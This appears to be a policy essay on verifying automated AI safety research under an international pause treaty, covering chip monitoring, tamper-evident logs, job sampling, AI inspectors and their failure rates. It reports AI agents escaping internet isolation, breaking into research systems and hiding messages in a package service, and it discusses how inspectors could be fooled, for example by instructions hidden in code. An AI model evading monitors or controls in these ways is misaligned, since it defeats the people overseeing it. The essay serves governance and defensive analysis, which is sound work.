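Opponents of an exemption can first object that developers could disguise capabilities research as safety work. If many did, even good inspectors would struggle. Suppose inspectors catch each disguised project with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If there are ten such projects, the chance of catching them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which will not reassure a rival that fears a single breakthrough. Under a flat ban on undirected AI research, inspectors would still have to find secret projects, but they would not have to work out the purpose of the ones they found.

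An exemption could also widen over time without anyone acting in bad faith. Drafters might begin with small open models. Safety researchers would then report, correctly, that some results from small models do not carry over to larger ones, and ask to include larger models. Eventually they would use the same argument to include frontier models, turning case B into case C. Voluntary limits have already loosened. The Future of Life Institute complains that in 2026 Anthropic dropped promises to pause unsafe development and removed important tripwires for recursive self-improvement from its safety policy. A treaty would be harder to loosen than a company's policy, particularly if the United States and China each had a veto.

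The most serious objection is that exempt laboratories would keep AI agents that could be used for a sudden breach. A state that wanted to break the agreement would already have the agents, chips and software, and would only need to give the agents new instructions. If the agents advanced capabilities at ten times the ordinary pace and rivals took 30 days to notice, the state would gain 300 days' worth of progress. The draft agreement gives an accused state five days to explain itself, which would allow another 50 days' worth.

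A ban on automated safety research would not remove this danger by itself, because any state that kept capable models and enough chips to serve ordinary customers could use them for AI research. An exemption would save such a state some time by giving it experienced staff and a tested system for coordinating the agents. Scher and colleagues accept a similar risk when they let existing chips keep running under supervision. They acknowledge that destroying the chips would give other states far longer to respond to a breach, but they want to preserve the safe uses of AI.

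The argument for an exemption is that a ban would prevent some safety research, though how much depends on the ban's terms. The red line in the MAIM proposal allows people to direct AI agents, so developers could keep much of the benefit of automating safety research without any exemption. They would lose that benefit if they did everything by hand for fear of breaking a vaguer or stricter rule. An exemption would therefore be valuable mainly as a promise that rivals will tolerate cases B and C.

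Supporters of a long halt have their own reason to want a safety exemption. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt might end once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, and they recognise that a secret project could defeat the halt before then. If supervised agents helped people reach that point sooner, the agreement would not have to hold for as long. No time would be saved if checking the agents' findings took people as long as doing the research themselves, which may well be true of some conceptual research.

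An exemption could also reduce secrecy. Under a ban with no exemptions, a developer that believed its automated safety research was essential would have to stop it or hide it. A hidden laboratory is harder to inspect, and a rival that discovered one would have good reason to assume its work was dangerous. If the exemption protected only declared work, honest developers would benefit from declaring theirs. The draft agreement uses the same incentive for chips by letting countries keep using them if they accept monitoring.

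The Soviet programme shows the limit of this argument. The Soviet government wanted weapons and did not give them up just because peaceful research was permitted, and a government that wanted a monopoly on AI would not give up that aim because of an exemption. But the exemption would leave an honest safety laboratory with little reason to stay undeclared, so rivals could treat an undeclared laboratory as suspicious without first working out what its agents were studying.

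## How a rival could verify what automated researchers are doing

A rival can see a large data centre in satellite images, but it would have to read the AI agents' code and logs to learn what they are working on, and developers have good reason to keep those secret.

### From power lines to research questions

Buildings and their electricity supply are the easiest things to observe. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for more than 50,000 American homes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellite images to reveal undeclared data centres easily, which is plausible for sites of this size. But 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car, and satellite images would not reveal them.

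Counting chips is harder because many are already in use. States could track new advanced chips from the factory, since few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents a draft treaty under which states would find existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one side demands access to a site it suspects. The paper argues that voluntary declarations would probably not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

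Once inspectors know where the chips are, tamper-evident cameras, which already help with nuclear verification, could show that nobody has moved them. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that chips could report their own location by timing signals from several landmarks. This would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country but not the building. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could refuse to install the necessary firmware.

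The draft treaty forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, the most the treaty allows in a training run without permission. They would take five years to perform 10²⁴, the treaty's absolute limit. The rule is a good defence against hidden training of frontier models, but it would do little to expose small alignment experiments. Sixteen H100s could have done all the training in Anthropic's August study in about 50 hours. The agents that designed the study's experiments ran on a far larger model, which would be harder to hide.

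Inspectors also need to know whether chips are training a model or running a finished one (inference). When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips exchange results continually. Chips that serve customers work in smaller groups, and their activity rises and falls with demand. Inspectors might recognise these patterns without reading any data. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access until tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that cannot switch from inference to training without authorisation.

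The distinction between training a model and running one is becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems, so the developer must run it many times to train it. Automated research also consists of running a model. Ten thousand agents designing the next frontier model might look much like a busy customer service system.

Establishing which model is running is harder still. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and later prove that a response came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They might, for example, show that a capabilities team had used an older model during Anthropic's promised 14-day wait. The proofs are expensive, adding 70 to 95 times the ordinary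 cost of a response, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). But proving one response in a thousand would add only 7 to 9.5% to the total bill, so inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. These proofs would not show why the model had been asked the question.

The purpose of the research is the hardest thing to observe. No instrument can measure it, so inspectors would have to infer it from the agents' instructions, code, experiments and results.

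The exemption determines how deeply inspectors must look. They could enforce a limit on models and computing power by monitoring chips and training runs. If the exemption depends on a declared purpose or a list of permitted activities, they have to examine the research itself. A rule requiring human approval is also difficult to check, because inspectors can confirm from a log that an engineer approved a change, but not that the engineer understood it. For case C, in which agents post-train the next frontier model to behave better, inspectors would need to know both what the agents were trying to achieve and what else the training changed.

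### A checking procedure

No governments are known to inspect each other's AI laboratories. An inspection procedure could combine existing tools with several that are still only proposed.

1. **Declare the work.** Before a project starts, the developer registers the research question, the models and data involved, the maximum computing power and the result that would count as success. OpenAI has argued for something similar within companies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. No agreement requires a company to show such documents to a foreign government.

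2. **Record it in tamper-evident form.** The developer logs every job and calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the fingerprint before it. It gives the rival only the latest fingerprint each day. The rival learns nothing about the work, but the developer can't alter an old entry without changing every later fingerprint. This technique is decades old. It does not show that an entry was true or that the log is complete, so inspectors would also compare the log with the chips. If 1,000 chips were available for a day and the log accounts for 21,000 chip-hours, the developer has 3,000 to explain.

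3. **Sample jobs and run them again.** Inspectors choose jobs at random after the developer has handed over the fingerprint, then repeat them on chips they trust. This would be cheap for small experiments. Repeating 500 half-hour jobs on 16 chips would take less than 16 hours. For large training runs, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, so that inspectors could repeat only the stretch between two of them. The results would not match exactly, because training varies slightly from run to run. Inspectors would need to allow for some difference, and a dishonest developer could try to hide small changes within that allowance. Nobody has shown that this works between rivals at the frontier.

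4. **Have an AI inspector read the code and logs.** The inspector works on the developer's premises and reports only whether each job complied with the declaration. Companies already use AI to monitor their own agents, but an inspector that two hostile governments trust is a proposal.

5. **Settle disputes.** If the inspector raises an alarm, the developer can explain the job, after which both sides examine it more closely or repeat it at a neutral site. A deadline would prevent the developer from using the dispute to gain time. Arms-control agreements offer models for this step, but no government has adopted one for AI research.

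The fourth step is AI-assisted inspection, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "speculative but increasingly plausible". A human inspector who reads a rival's code may remember a valuable idea or pass it on. The developer could erase an AI inspector after each visit and restrict what it sends out. Five hundred yes-or-no verdicts contain at most 500 bits of information, roughly one line of text, so it would be very hard to smuggle out a training method in them.

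A verdict without reasons is also hard to challenge. If the AI inspector reports only that job 317 broke the rules, the developer can't answer the accusation and the rival can't judge it. Each explanation makes the system fairer but reveals more about the developer's work. A sensible compromise would be to give only the verdict at first and release details only about disputed jobs.

The inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would determine whether a facility is creating new destabilising models. Enforcing an exemption would be harder because inspectors would also have to judge the purpose of the work, which the code may not reveal. Their answers would be more reliable if the declaration set limits they could test, such as a maximum gain on capability tests.

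### What an alarm would mean

Suppose a fraction *f* of a laboratory's jobs are forbidden, the inspector recognises a forbidden job with probability *d*, and it examines *n* jobs chosen at random. The chance that it catches at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

If 1% of jobs are forbidden and the inspector recognises half of the forbidden jobs it examines, each sampled job has a 0.5% chance of exposing a breach. With 500 sampled jobs, the chance of catching at least one breach is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

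False alarms make this a weaker deterrent than it appears. If the inspector wrongly flags 1% of permitted jobs, a sample of 500 produces an average of about five false alarms and 2.5 true ones, so only about a third of the alarms are correct.

An honest laboratory would also produce about five alarms, with a 99% chance of at least one. A single alarm is therefore almost no evidence of cheating. The number of alarms is only slightly more informative. If a rival made an accusation only after ten or more alarms, it would wrongly accuse an honest laboratory in about 3% of inspections and catch the cheating one in only about 22%.

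The numbers get worse if the breaches are rarer or better disguised.

| Forbidden jobs | Share recognised | Jobs sampled | Chance of catching a breach | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 500 | 92% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 5% | 500 | 22% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 22% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,000 | 92% | 2.5 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 50,000 | 92% | 2.5 | 500 |

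A larger sample restores the chance of detection but multiplies the false alarms. The formula also assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent. If there is a 20% chance that the developer has found a disguise that always works, the chance of detection can't exceed 80%, however many jobs the inspector reads. And the formula treats all jobs alike, although one large training run matters more than a thousand small tests. Inspectors should give jobs that use more computing power a higher chance of being sampled.

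A second examination of each alarm would help a great deal. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. Each inspection would still have about a 90% chance of catching the cheating laboratory in the first example. But an honest laboratory would have a 9.5% chance of a confirmed false alarm at each inspection, and a 70% chance of at least one over a year of monthly inspections. If the rival initially thought that one laboratory in ten was cheating, a confirmed alarm at a single inspection would raise its estimate only to about 50%.

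Those odds might justify a longer inspection, but they would be a terrible basis for attacking a data centre. To keep an honest laboratory's risk of a confirmed false alarm below 1% a year, the whole procedure could wrongly confirm a violation in no more than about one in 600,000 permitted jobs. To show with 95% confidence that the procedure met this standard, the two sides would have to test it on about 1.8 million permitted jobs without an error.

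Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification to make mistaken escalation less likely. For that to work, an alarm must have mild consequences at first, such as entitling the rival to a larger sample or to see one job in full. Without such a rule, a government that already wanted to sabotage a project would get a new pretext almost every month.

Catching very rare breaches requires an AI that reads every record instead of a sample. In 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. If each incident had filled as many as 1,000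 transcripts, a random sample of 500 would have had only about a 0.4% chance of including any of those transcripts.

The search shows that AI can read records on the necessary scale. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because an AI agent overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling material for METR. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with a developer that wanted them to miss something. Internet access is also easier to search for than the purpose of an experiment, because it leaves recognisable traces, such as web addresses, and the purpose may leave none.

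### What sampling cannot catch

Inspectors who sample jobs may find a forbidden one, but they can't see how people later use the results of permitted research. Suppose exempt agents find a way to teach a model honesty with a tenth of the usual examples, and an engineer then uses the same method to teach a model programming. The red line forbids neither the agents' work, which was all real safety research, nor the engineer's, which is human-directed. The developer has gained a capability from automated research without running any forbidden job for an inspector to find.

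Scher and colleagues would check restrictions on research partly through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, few enough to make this feasible. Automation weakens the method, because agents can do work that would otherwise need many people, any of whom might blow the whistle. But it also helps, because agents leave far more written evidence than human scientists do, and a developer can start each project with agents that remember nothing from the last one.

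But keeping agents apart is difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some research systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes how agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages in a service for storing software packages. An inspector reading only the official communication logs would have missed them. Agents that break into research systems might also alter the logs, which is a reason to send the fingerprints outside the company quickly.

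Inspectors who visit only declared laboratories learn nothing about undeclared ones. A state could run a safety laboratory that passes every inspection and copy its agents to a secret site. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to understand the implications of superintelligence. Better algorithms would also make smaller sites dangerous. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection.

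Either side might also compromise the inspector. The developer controls everything an AI inspector reads, so it could hide instructions in the code telling the inspector to approve the job. The rival would not trust an inspector supplied by the developer, but a rival that supplied its own could train it to raise false alarms in response to a secret signal. If they used an open model that both sides had examined, the developer could test disguises on its own copy until one worked.

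Each side could instead bring its own inspector model and keep it secret until the visit. Both models would read the same jobs on a sealed computer, and a disagreement would start the dispute procedure. This would protect against a bribed or faulty inspector, but not against weaknesses the two models shared. The two sides could measure some of these by secretly planting forbidden jobs and counting how many each inspector found.

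### What a foreign rival could learn from domestic checks

Checks inside the United States offer some evidence of what verification can achieve under much easier conditions than a rival would face. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the company's report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

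Some readers of the internal version of the report thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. A foreign government that relied on the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

The review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers had no access to Anthropic's systems. With more access, they might have reached a firmer conclusion. They assessed the danger from the models, not whether the company's research served its declared purpose, but the two questions depend on much of the same evidence. If Anthropic's monitoring misses some of what its agents do, an inspector who relies on that monitoring will miss it too.

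Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Publishing such a critical review is a good sign, but a rival government can't know whether Anthropic has vetoed others. Anthropic did redact parts of METR's later assessment of the company's research speed to keep evidence from competitors, including the Chinese laboratories whose government would most want to see it.

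Anthropic has since given METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from October six METR staff could use internal tools almost as freely as the company's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Dario Amodei has called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

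Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also houses some of those employees. These objections would matter even more to China, which has no particular reason to trust an American nonprofit. China would want its own inspectors, but Anthropic would be unlikely to give Chinese officials the access it gives METR.

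OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks its research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how the system works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If a job has to stop, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the system refuses the job's next request for model output. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from permissions that the system stores temporarily. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, every job it covers loses access to model output.

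A foreign government could learn from these descriptions that a large developer can keep a central list of its research jobs and stop them individually. Inspectors need such a list to draw a sample. The government could not learn whether the list is complete, what the jobs are for, or whether OpenAI would stop one that alarmed only a rival.

The system is more interesting as a model for one that rival governments could share. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention a "joint off-switch" as a multilateral alternative to sabotage. If two governments could halt a disputed job within a minute, neither would need to damage a power station to stop it, and other safety research in the same data centre could continue. But each would worry that the other might use the switch to slow its research. A system that stops all work when it fails would also attract saboteurs, who could halt a whole laboratory's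 research by disabling it.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to decide to act. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but that the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI was dealing with its own agent on its own computers, whereas two governments would first have to agree that a breach had occurred, or agree in advance that either could stop a job before they had settled the question.
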